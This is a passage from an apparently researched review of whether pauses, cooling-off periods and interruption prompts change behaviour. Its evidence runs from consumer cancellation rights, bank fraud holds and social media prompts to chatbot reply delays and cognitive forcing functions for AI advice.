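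Inertia is another reason buyers don't cancel. Canceling means admitting a mistake and perhaps having an awkward conversation, and some of the dissatisfied buyers in 1981 said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. People also overestimate how reliably they will cancel. A cooling-off period can therefore make a bad purchase more likely, because a buyer who thinks "I can always send it back" may agree to something they would otherwise have refused. Salespeople can use the right to cancel as part of their pitch.

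Research at Deakin University in Australia suggests that the default is the problem. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, reports that people with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

### Could the right work without anyone using it?

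Low use could also mean that the right to cancel is working. Sellers who know that customers can cancel may stop using tactics that customers will regret, so few people need to cancel. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern acknowledged both this possibility and the possibility that the right does no good.

Deterrence needs a credible threat, and some made-up numbers show how large it has to be. Suppose a polite salesperson makes 20 sales in 100 visits and a pushy one makes 30. If a canceled sale costs the seller nothing beyond the sale itself, being pushy pays until a third of the pushy seller's customers cancel:

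30 × (1 − 1/3) = 20

If only 2% cancel, the pushy seller still keeps about 29 sales. The real threshold would be lower for a seller who has already paid a commission or ordered materials, but it seems unlikely to fall to 2%.

The direct evidence for deterrence is mostly testimony. Officials and consumer groups told the FTC that complaints had dropped sharply after their states passed cooling-off laws, and one Maryland group said it had received no complaints about in-home sales since. But these witnesses supported the laws, and they weren't comparing their states with states without one. Michigan's consumer council still received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year despite the state's law, and only seven of those customers had tried to cancel within three days.

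Hard selling still existed in 2010. Without being asked, 14 of the 200 businesses in Sovern's survey mentioned other sellers' high-pressure tactics. Cooling-off periods probably do little to deter such tactics.

The right to cancel is at least cheap, since more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered a question about cost said it had cost them nothing or very little. But having a cooling-off period in law may lead legislators to think they have dealt with the problem.

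### What happens when the wait comes first?

The best measurement of how a delay affects purchases comes from car dealerships. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers some of the loss when a car is stolen or written off and the ordinary insurance payout is less than the owner paid or still owes. British dealers sold it alongside the car. It was poor value, as insurers paid out about £10 in claims for every £100 customers paid. In a survey, 59% of buyers hadn't thought about GAP insurance until the day they bought it.

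From September 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, made dealers wait two clear days between introducing the insurance and completing the sale. Customers could still buy it the next day if they contacted the dealer themselves, so the rule mainly restrained dealers. Dealers also had to give customers written information, including that they could buy the insurance elsewhere.

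Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, estimate that the changes reduced dealers' sales by 16% to 23%. Actual sales fell much less, from 1,012,000 in the year before to 946,000 in the year after, and then recovered to 996,000. The estimate is larger because it also counts lost growth, since more people were buying cars on credit, which should have increased demand. Brauner and colleagues predicted that growth using a comparison product whose sales had previously followed the same trend, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the two products' sales can be compared.

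Most of the customers the dealers lost seem to have gone without GAP insurance. Sales by independent sellers rose, but by no more than 8% to 13% of the dealers' lost sales. The FCA had expected most of these customers to switch to a cheaper seller. The FCA's own economists wrote the evaluation, and it counts in their favor that they reported such a large forecasting error.

The evaluation can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the leaflet. Customers generally found the time to think more useful than the written information, but 63% of those who bought from a dealer believed they had completed the purchase on the same day. Some dealers may have ignored the rule, and some buyers may have forgotten when they signed the paperwork, especially the half who had made up their minds before they bought the car.

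Some people who dropped out may have wanted the insurance and been willing to pay extra for convenience, so not every lost sale is a success. Brauner and colleagues think there were few such people. They estimate that consumers gain £26 million to £28 million a year, against ongoing costs to firms of about £1 million.

A fall of roughly a fifth is far larger than the share of American customers who cancel. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because insurance and home improvements are very different products, but we would expect such a gap if inertia matters.

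### The 24-hour wait for crypto

Under rules introduced in October 2023, Britain has also required people to wait before buying cryptocurrency from a company for the first time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calls this a cooling-off period, though it comes before the purchase. According to Blockworks' *UK Regulator's New Crypto Rules Include 'Cooling-off Period' for Investors*, an FCA executive justified the rules by saying that many people regret buying hastily.

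When a new customer asks to see an offer to invest, the company must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. It must then let the customer continue or leave, and give both options equal prominence. Equal prominence is a sensible requirement, because a company could otherwise end the wait with a large "Buy now" button and a tiny link to leave.

The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* found that every company it reviewed had introduced the required cooling-off period, but this doesn't show whether the wait changed anyone's mind. To measure its effect on abandonment, the regulator would need to know how many people asked for an offer and never came back, and how many dropped out before the rule existed. Even then, some who left might have bought from a company abroad.

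The wait also applies only once per company, so someone who has had an account for a year can put their savings into a coin at 2 a.m. without waiting, after watching its price double. They seem more likely to be in a hot state then than when they opened the account.

### Do slower loans help borrowers?

People who take out high-cost loans often need the money immediately, so a delay could either protect them from a rash loan or leave them unable to pay for a repair they need to get to work. Counting abandoned applications wouldn't show which had happened, so repayment is a better measure.

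*Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied a digital lender in Mexico using a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. Borrowers were 21% less likely to default when their loans took twenty hours to arrive instead of ten.

That is a large effect for ten extra hours. Borrowers may put the money to better use when it arrives later, or the most impulsive ones may drop out. The difference matters because borrowers who drop out may get the money from a faster lender instead. The study also compares two speeds at a single company, and a legal waiting period of several days for every lender could have quite different effects.

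Burlando and colleagues argue that selectively slowing down credit could also make lenders more profitable. If so, lenders have a reason to introduce delays voluntarily. This is unusual for designed friction, since casinos, for example, generally don't make more money when people stop gambling.

### Holding suspicious payments

A bank can delay one suspicious payment instead of making everyone wait. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual. The bank has to establish its grounds by the end of the next business day, tell the customer about the delay, and release the money as soon as it is satisfied. It must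 also cover interest and late fees that the delay causes, but not losses from a missed investment.

It is hard to tell how much fraud these holds have prevented, because a separate rule took effect three weeks before they began. It requires banks to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, and so gives banks a strong reason to stop scams even without holds. Losses were also already falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the holds with a decline that began before them. PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), from Britain's payments regulator, puts losses at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier.

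The cost of false alarms is easier to see, because scams are such a small share of payments. At Starling, the large bank with the highest rate, customers reported 131 scam payments per million in 2024. Suppose its software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged only one legitimate payment in a thousand:

Scams held: 0.8 × 131 ≈ 105

Legitimate payments held: 0.001 × 999,869 ≈ 1,000

Even with software that good, the bank would delay almost ten honest payments for every scam. It could improve the ratio by checking only large payments to new recipients, but those include house purchases. Conveyancers, who handle the legal side of property sales, raised this worry in The Global Treasurer's *New Four-Day Freeze on Suspicious Payments Sparks Mortgage Concerns* (2024).

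The FCA expects banks to record how many payments they delay and how many of those turn out to be legitimate, which are the right numbers to collect. A survey by a crypto trade group, which has an interest in the result, found that British banks block or delay about 40% of crypto transactions (Payment Expert, 2026). That figure combines short holds with outright refusals, and it doesn't show how many of the payments were going to fraudsters.

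The US offers better evidence that holds help. By 2020, thirty states had passed laws that allow, but don't require, financial advisers or brokers to delay a suspicious withdrawal by an older client, typically for up to 15 to 25 days, and to telephone someone the client trusts. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) uses the states' different adoption dates to make a difference-in-differences estimate of the laws' effect. It estimates that reports of suspected abuse fell by 0.03 standard deviations by the first year and 0.07 by the second. An earlier draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the fall at 4% to 6% of suspected cases.

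Police records also showed a drop in financial crimes against older people, particularly high-value ones. That drop is harder to explain than the fall in reports, which could just mean that quick phone calls had cleared up more false alarms.

The pause itself may account for only a little of the benefit. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that staff resolve nine cases out of ten by contacting the trusted person, and use a hold only as a last resort. The laws also helped socially isolated people most. That would make sense if the laws work mainly by getting someone else to step in, since people with few friends are less likely to be warned of a scam by anyone but their adviser.

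The trusted person can also be the one stealing. Family members were suspects in 36% of cases in one sample of elder abuse, and average losses were about three times as high when the victim knew the perpetrator as when the perpetrator was a stranger. Advisers don't have to call a trusted person they suspect.

California's legislature passed a bill that would have required banks to hold suspicious transactions for three days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could delay legitimate transactions and undermine older people's independence, according to Financial Planning's *As elder fraud explodes, banks beat back duty to call cops*.

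### When someone coaches the victim through the pause

Of the purchases and payments discussed here, scams most resemble a fast conversation, because the pressure to act comes from the conversation itself. Suppose a man gets a call saying that his grandson is in jail and needs $9,000 within the hour. An expert quoted in American Banker's *States are holding banks more accountable for elder fraud* explains that people want to get rid of such fear as soon as possible, and paying the scammer seems like a way to do that.

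If a banking app makes a scam victim wait ten seconds, the scammer is still on the phone. The scammer can tell the victim to ignore the warning, claim that banks always ask these questions, and suggest saying the money is for a new roof. Someone craving another spin on a slot machine may calm down if left alone, but a scammer can renew the victim's fear whenever it starts to fade.

A longer hold gives the victim a chance to hang up and phone his grandson. The British government made a similar argument in *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, which said that extra time would help banks "break the spell". But four days also let a fraudster call back repeatedly. The delay helps mainly if the victim hears from somebody else during it, and the bank has to arrange that contact.

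Many scam victims aren't frightened. Purchase scams, in which people pay for something that never arrives, made up 73% of British cases in 2024 but only 27% of the money lost. Investment scams were 4% of cases and 25% of the losses, so the average one cost about 17 times as much as the average purchase scam. A person who has spent weeks talking to a charming scammer posing as a broker may be calm, optimistic and sure of their decision. Giving them time to cool off won't help, because what they need is to learn that the broker is a fraud.

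Customers may not believe their bank when it tells them they are being scammed. Companies that responded to the FCA's consultation warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster can react to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. The FCA therefore made clear that banks may use the delay to talk customers out of paying by other means. If that fails, the second bank has to spot the scam on its own, and the customer now knows which questions to expect.

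## Do interruption prompts in apps work, and do they wear off?

A bank can hold a payment for four days, but a social media company that held every post that long would soon lose its users. Apps mostly use prompts that take a few seconds and leave the decision to the person, and a chat interface could easily do the same. But anyone can tap through such a prompt, and someone who sees it forty times a day probably will.

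### Which part of the prompt does the work?

The app one sec puts a pop-up between people and the apps they think they open too often. Someone who taps Instagram sees a message asking them to think about it, waits a moment, and can then continue or back out. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also came to make 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, those figures imply about 60% fewer actual openings, close to the 57% that Grüning and colleagues report:

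1 − (0.63 × 0.64) ≈ 0.60

The first effect is easier to attribute to the app than the second. People tend to install an app like this when they are fed up with their phone habits, and some would have cut down anyway.

Grüning and colleagues then tested the three parts separately in an online experiment, in which 500 people chose whether to watch social media clips. The option to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message did not.

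An easy exit may matter so much because people often open these apps without deciding to. Someone who opens an app out of habit only needs a chance to close it. That would also explain why the logout button had so little effect on Norwegian gamblers, who were in the middle of a game they wanted to play.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested a version of the one sec app on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The app recorded two weeks of ordinary use, and then each teenager got one of three prompts, chosen at random, for four weeks.

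| Prompt | When it appeared | Backed out when prompted | Change in daily time on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-second wait, then a choice to continue or not | Every opening | 27.6% | −36% |
| Choosing how many minutes to spend | Every opening | 22.6% | −31% |
| Questions about reasons and feelings | Every fifth opening | 13.8% | Negligible |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the questions appeared only a fifth as often as the wait. But even when they appeared, teenagers backed out half as often as after the wait. Along with the failed message in the online experiment, this suggests that asking people to reflect achieves less than designers hope. However, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports that MindPhone, an app that asks people about their intentions when they unlock their phones, reduced habitual use over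 14 days.

The experiment had no group without prompts, but the teenagers who got the questions are a reasonable substitute. They knew an app was tracking them and lived through the same school term, but their use barely changed. So neither the tracking nor the school term is likely to explain why the other two groups cut back by a third.

The Danish researchers argue that the wait made teenagers reconsider. The option to back out appeared only after the six seconds were up, so nobody could use it to avoid waiting. The argument is fair, but the same screen also asked the teenagers whether they still wanted to open the app, and that question may have been a large part of why they reconsidered.

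The hassle of waiting probably contributed too. With the wait, the number of sessions fell by 59%, but the average session grew 40% longer. When every visit requires a six-second wait, it makes sense to visit less often and stay longer. A study that counted only openings would therefore overstate the reduction in total time spent in the app.

Teenagers in the waiting group generally liked the experience (56% called it positive and 10% negative), and their satisfaction with social media didn't fall. But their well-being didn't improve, so an hour less on social media each day may not have prevented much harm, at least within four weeks. They may also have spent some of that hour on social media elsewhere. The app tracked only the phone apps that participants had linked to it, and the researchers couldn't check whether they had linked them all, so a teenager who switched to TikTok on a tablet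 would appear to have cut back.

Both studies involved people with a stake in the result. Riedel created one sec, and the app's website lists Grüning as its lead scientist. They also worked with the Danish authority on its experiment. Random assignment and automatic logging leave less room for bias than a survey would, but a test by a team with no connection to the app would be useful.

### Thinking twice about an insult

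People who open Instagram out of boredom do it from habit and are usually calm. Posting an insult is closer to sending the angry message from the car. In early 2021 Twitter, now X, ran a six-week randomised test of a prompt for people about to post an offensive reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 users, half of whom could get the prompt.

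When one of those users pressed "Reply", software estimated how likely the text was to contain threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. If the likelihood was high enough, Twitter showed the draft again with buttons to post it, edit it or delete it. The prompt imposed no delay, so an angry user could post the reply with one more tap.

| What happened to the reply | Out of 100 prompted replies |
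|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Canceled | 9 |
| Edited to be milder | 8 |
| Edited but just as offensive | 13 |
| Edited to be more offensive | 1 |

The split between kinds of edits is approximate because it comes from a sample of 100 edited replies. Some edits changed nothing that mattered, and others replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. In all, about 17% of replies were canceled or became milder.

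The effect on the total number of offensive replies was smaller. Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 over the six weeks, compared with 6.2 in the control group, a fall of 6.4%. This is probably mainly because Twitter limited the prompts to two per person per day. In the control group, only about 2.1 of the 6.2 offensive replies per person met the conditions for a prompt. If a third of offensive replies trigger a prompt and 17% of those improve, the total should fall by a little under 6%, close to the observed fall. Twitter might have prevented more offensive replies by prompting people every time, if they kept paying attention.

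The software that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so an insult disguised to escape detection would have counted as an improvement. But at least some of the improvement was real. People who read the edited replies judged 34% of them not to be toxic, compared with only 5% of the replies they had judged before the trial that would have triggered the prompt.

The prompt may also have kept some arguments from escalating. When other people answered a prompted reply, 2.9% of their answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% of answers to similar replies in the control group. The difference is small, and the comparison isn't quite fair because canceled replies can't get answers. If people tended to cancel their worst insults, the replies they still posted would attract fewer insults even if the prompt had no other effect.

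Katsaros and colleagues also expected people to delete fewer tweets afterward, since the prompt should have stopped some tweets they would regret. The trial found no change in deletions, but it could hardly have detected one, because each person canceled only about 0.2 replies on average and the margin of error for deletions was about 0.8 per person. So the trial doesn't show whether people were glad they had held back.

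All three researchers worked for Twitter, which paid for the study. But they reported the failed prediction and the asterisks, and a company inventing a result to impress people would probably have chosen an effect larger than 6%.

Twitter's prompt combined a message with a chance to back out. *Thinking before posting?* (Van Royen, Poels and colleagues, 2017) compared messages with a delay. It measured how willing 321 teenagers aged 15 and 16 were to harass someone on a social network, before and after they saw one of three reflective messages or simply waited. Willingness fell in every group, including the one that only waited. This fits the finding that the message in the app one sec added nothing. But teenagers asked the same question twice may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted, and the study measured what they said they would do rather than what they actually sent to classmates.

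### Ten seconds on Facebook

*Facebook Regrets to Privacy Nudges* (2013) describes the first pilot of the Facebook countdown mentioned at the start, in which 21 users got one of three changes to the site. In one version, users saw only a ten-second countdown and could edit or cancel the post before the time ran out. Another added a comment on the post's tone, such as a warning that other people might see it as negative.

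The most striking case is a man who made over seven fewer posts a day once the countdown began. He had made ten posts on sensitive topics beforehand and none afterward. He said the timer had made him realize many of his posts weren't necessary. However, he was also one of the users whose posts vanished because of a technical fault, and he complained that the application was "eating" them. Another man believed the timer had made him post less, but the logs showed no change.

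Users disliked the comments on tone and thought the software picked out single words and missed the context. One man posted about the warning and added, with a swear word, that he didn't care. He also drafted a post about wanting to swear much more to see how Facebook would react, but canceled it. *Gradual Interventions*, a 2026 paper on social media overuse, calls this kind of resistance "reactance" and notes that it can make a prompt less effective over time.

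A later trial by the same team, with 28 users over six weeks, again drew mixed reactions. Neither trial was large enough to show that a countdown prevents angry posts.

The team had also surveyed Facebook users about posts they regretted, and one answer shows the limits of any prompt that asks people to think. The respondent had called someone a desperate loser online. The respondent knew at the time that the post would hurt and that they would probably regret it, but didn't care. A prompt would have given this person no new information, and a ten-second delay would probably not have made them care.

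Longer reflection doesn't guarantee better writing either. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) tested four ways of getting 72 people to take more time before posting an opinion in an online debate. All four made people take longer, but none produced better comments than the others. An earlier study of 100 people by the same team suggested that there is a best amount of time to spend on a short comment, and that extra time mainly helps people who would otherwise rush.

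### Do people stop noticing?

Twitter's prompt had its largest effect the first time people saw it. They canceled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one, while the share they sent unchanged rose. Katsaros and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed the same people from one prompt to the next, so the worst offenders being the only ones to reach a fifth prompt doesn't fully explain it.

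This looks like habituation, but people may also have started censoring themselves before they pressed "Reply", so that the prompt increasingly caught only the insults they really meant. The study gives this some support, since 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group ever wrote a fifth reply that qualified for a prompt. (The paper's discussion puts the drop at 20%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Some people in the prompted group may just have learned which words triggered the prompt.

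Studies of computer security warnings show habituation more clearly because they measure attention directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. If people respond to prompts in apps the same way, they will pay much less attention to a prompt after the first time they see it.

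In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined over the week, though it partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded mobile app permission warnings much less as the weeks went by.

Changing the warning's appearance helped. Participants who saw a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears, also heeded it less over time, but the decline was much slower, and they still heeded it at a high rate after three weeks. According to the BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the slight changes led people to follow warnings 20% more of the time.

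The evidence for showing a warning less often is more indirect. Attention recovered somewhat after a night without warnings, which suggests that gaps help. Anthony Vance, quoted in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), advised designers to use as few warnings as possible and make them look new. But teenagers in Denmark saw the reflection questions on only one in five app openings, and the rate of backing out still peaked on the first day.

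Novelty may also help security warnings more than prompts about angry messages. A warning that a flashlight app is requesting access to your contacts gives you new information, so the design mostly needs to get you to look at it. "Do you want to send this?" gives no new information the second time, even in a different color, so a varied design could get the woman in the car to notice the question again without giving her any new reason to say no.

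An enforced wait should hold up better than a message, because people who learn to ignore the message would still have to sit through the six seconds. The Danish results fit this idea. Teenagers backed out most often on the first day and somewhat less often afterward, but their social media use stayed lower for the full four weeks. Whether the reduction would have lasted a year is unknown.

### Reminders that time is up

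Teenagers in the Danish planning group were more likely to stop while using an app than when opening it, even though interrupting people mid-use is harder. When they reached the time limit they had just set for themselves, a screen-time reminder asked whether they wanted to stop, and they did 43.5% of the time. They had backed out at only 22.5% of the prompts on opening an app.

That doesn't prove that reminders work better than prompts at the start. Many of the teenagers may have been about to stop anyway when they reached the limit. To continue, they also had to do a small chore, such as tracing a pattern with a finger, and set a new limit. The reminders rarely appeared, because most sessions ended well before the limit.

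Adults have tried something similar with an app called Wellspent. When users pass a session limit they have chosen, it fills the screen and lets them quit or continue. In a three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to have the app or not. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that the app reduced the time people spent on the social media apps that troubled them most, but didn't significantly improve their confidence in their self-control or their scores for problematic social media use. With 35 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

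The effects of weaker reminders seem to fade quickly. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a 2025 experiment using built-in iPhone features, participants could easily opt out, and their old pattern of phone use began to return after a few days. The Danish authority, citing news coverage of lawsuit documents, says TikTok's daily time-limit reminders for teenagers appear to have had minimal effect.

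*Before You Scroll Again* (Shahu, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that strict lockouts reduce use more than notifications do, but that users often find them frustrating. That frustration matters because most of these tools are voluntary. Someone who is sick of one sec can delete it, whereas a gambler in Norway can't turn off the 90-second break.

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) studied how people used one sec in ordinary life over a long period. Users made fewer attempts to open the apps they were trying to avoid, but they also took periodic breaks from the prompts. They came back from those breaks overusing their phones, then quickly recovered once the prompts returned. The prompts evidently still worked on people who had seen them many times, but old habits came back when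 the prompts stopped.

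## What happens when a chatbot answers slowly or makes the user do more?

A designer can slow people down without showing them a prompt, by making a chatbot's replies start later. The usual measure of that wait is time to first token, the time between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply. (A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.) Most chatbots then stream the reply, so the text appears bit by bit as the model writes it:

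time until the answer is complete = time to first token + length of answer ÷ streaming speed

At 25 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 12 seconds to stream. If the first token appears after 2 seconds, the answer is complete after 14 seconds. If the first token appears after 20 seconds, the answer is complete after 32 seconds, and the user has nothing to read for the first 20 seconds.

### Waiting 2, 9 or 20 seconds

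In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began. While waiting, people saw only a pulsing cursor and couldn't send anything else, so each wait was an enforced pause.

About half the participants had to create something, such as a slogan or the missing middle of an article. The rest had to give advice, for example by improving a draft reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Each person did three tasks.

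The length of the wait had no detectable effect on what people did. They sent about as many prompts after long waits as after short ones, and copied and pasted text about as often. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

But the wait did affect what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.76 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. They also found the answers more useful with a 9-second wait (6.44) than with a 2-second one (6.19). The paper's summary says that people found the answers more useful with a 20-second wait than with a 2-second one as well, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

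These effects are small, and everyone liked the answers. Tan and colleagues compared the waits on 13 ratings, including six for workload, and found an effect on only these two. The usefulness result in particular could easily be due to chance.

### Can a delay make an answer look better than it is?

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, though the software was deliberately holding the reply back. Only five people, all with 9-second waits, said they had used the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

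A pause meant to prevent harm can fail if it raises users' trust in the chatbot's answer without making them more careful. Suppose the woman who is furious with her brother asks a chatbot to draft her message, and a nasty draft appears after nine seconds. If she assumes the chatbot has weighed every word, she may read the draft less critically than if it had appeared at once.

A slow answer might make people check the information less, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this. People said they trusted the information about equally after every wait, though they did credit the chatbot with thought that the delay only suggested.

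Tan and colleagues use the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation that imitates mental effort. They worry that it may mislead novices more easily than experts, and recommend telling users about deliberate delays or letting them control the pace. They also suggest that makers of writing assistants might slow down replies on purpose. Makers may find it hard to follow both pieces of advice, because users might stop seeing a delay as thought once they know it is artificial.

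Such a delay may also have little benefit in ordinary use. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Some answers took longer than usual because the model's provider was busy, regardless of the question. In conversations where this happened, slower answers were no more likely to win. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning had a 95% confidence interval of −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points.

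Slower answers made visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question. About 23% of visitors asked one, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or longer. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from another website, slower replies also made people less likely to continue, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made participants less willing to use the system, so people may react more strongly to delays when they are talking to a virtual character.

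The way an answer appeared had a much larger effect than the wait. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which filled the screen almost instantly. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when voters watched it stream and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters were rewarding visible effort or just found the streamed text easier to follow.

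These results don't contradict the experiment by Tan and colleagues, because that experiment delayed only the first word, while congestion can slow the whole answer. Still, Chen and colleagues advise against adding delays to make answers seem more thoughtful, which seems right. A general slowdown is also a blunt way to prevent harm, since it discourages a person asking for a recipe as much as one composing a threat.

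### Making people think before they take advice

Other research tries to prevent over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, to advice from AI.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others met one of three obstacles:

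- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first, and could then revise it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 48% | 27% |
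| No AI | – | 49% |

The obstacles helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. And across all the questions, people who faced an obstacle picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, barely more than the 56% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. As the AI was right three-quarters of the time, we can estimate how often each group was right when the AI was:

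Immediate: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

Obstacle: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

The estimate is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but it suggests that the obstacles made people somewhat more skeptical of good advice as well as bad.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three obstacles, though only a few dozen people tried each one. So a plain 30-second wait may work about as well as making people choose first. This wait probably had a better chance of prompting thought than the waits in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, because people could see the meal and work out their own answer to compare with the AI's. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan has less to check the slogan against.

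When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit may also depend on how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Among people who enjoy it, the obstacles raised the share of wrong-suggestion cases in which they got both the ingredient and the replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace, so the obstacles also helped people who enjoy hard thinking less.

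Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to generative AI in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before seeing its draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

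The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more mentally taxing. Asking both these and the what-if questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Users' preferences therefore seem to be a poor guide to which friction works. People in the number-copying experiment similarly overestimated how well they had used their lockouts.

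### Six ways to make the user do more

Chen and Gero tested frictions that apply to every turn of a chat. They built six, two for each of the three mechanisms they had found in earlier designs. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one with each friction, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one alone. After each paragraph, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt it was their own.

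| Mechanism | Friction | Increase in ownership over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| User contributes | The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| User contributes | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Restricted access | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |
| Restricted access | The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | 1.21 |
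| Changed output | The chatbot writes only one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Changed output | The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |

All six frictions increased the workload, the time taken and the sense of ownership. But writing without a chatbot increased ownership by 2.71, more than any of the frictions did, and was quicker on average than using a chatbot with friction. A paragraph took about three minutes with ChatGPT and more than six with the 20-word rule. For such a short task, people who wanted to feel that the work was theirs would have done better to write it themselves.

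The effects on memory were less consistent. Participants recalled much more of what they wrote alone than of what they wrote with ChatGPT (scores of 0.88 and 0.38 out of 1). Five of the six frictions improved recall. Drafting an answer first did not, perhaps because the chatbot then supplied a finished text anyway.

Participants also had to pick out which of four sentences they had written. Judging by the averages, 15 of the 24 recognized their sentence from the ChatGPT paragraph, compared with all 24 when the chatbot wrote one sentence at a time and 23 when it only asked questions. No other friction made a significant difference. With one question per paragraph and only 24 people, the exact ranking could easily change in a larger study.

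Chen and Gero judged a friction productive if it directed people's effort toward the writing or the chatbot's ideas. Long lockouts, which they dropped, directed effort toward neither, and even the 15-second version partly failed in the same way. One participant became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info", and another gave up on the chatbot's text and wrote the paragraph without it.

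Participants also found ways around the rules. One reached the 20-word minimum by padding prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another did so by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies. They did this to finish a dull paragraph, and would presumably try at least as hard if they were angry.

Requiring effort also affected users' intentions more than giving them information did in an experiment on the environmental cost of AI-generated images. Some users had to search for existing images and specify what they wanted before the AI would make a new one. *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows*, an Oregon State University announcement (Lundeberg, 2026), reports that this strengthened their intention to use AI responsibly. Messages about AI's environmental impact increased users' trust but tended not to change their intentions, which is similar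 to the risk with slow answers.

The reported results are about what people intend to do, although the announcement says such designs are likely to reduce unnecessary AI use. People who have just been made to search for existing images may say they will be more careful in future without generating fewer images. The paper, *Pausing for Reflection* (2026), appeared in *Science Communication*.

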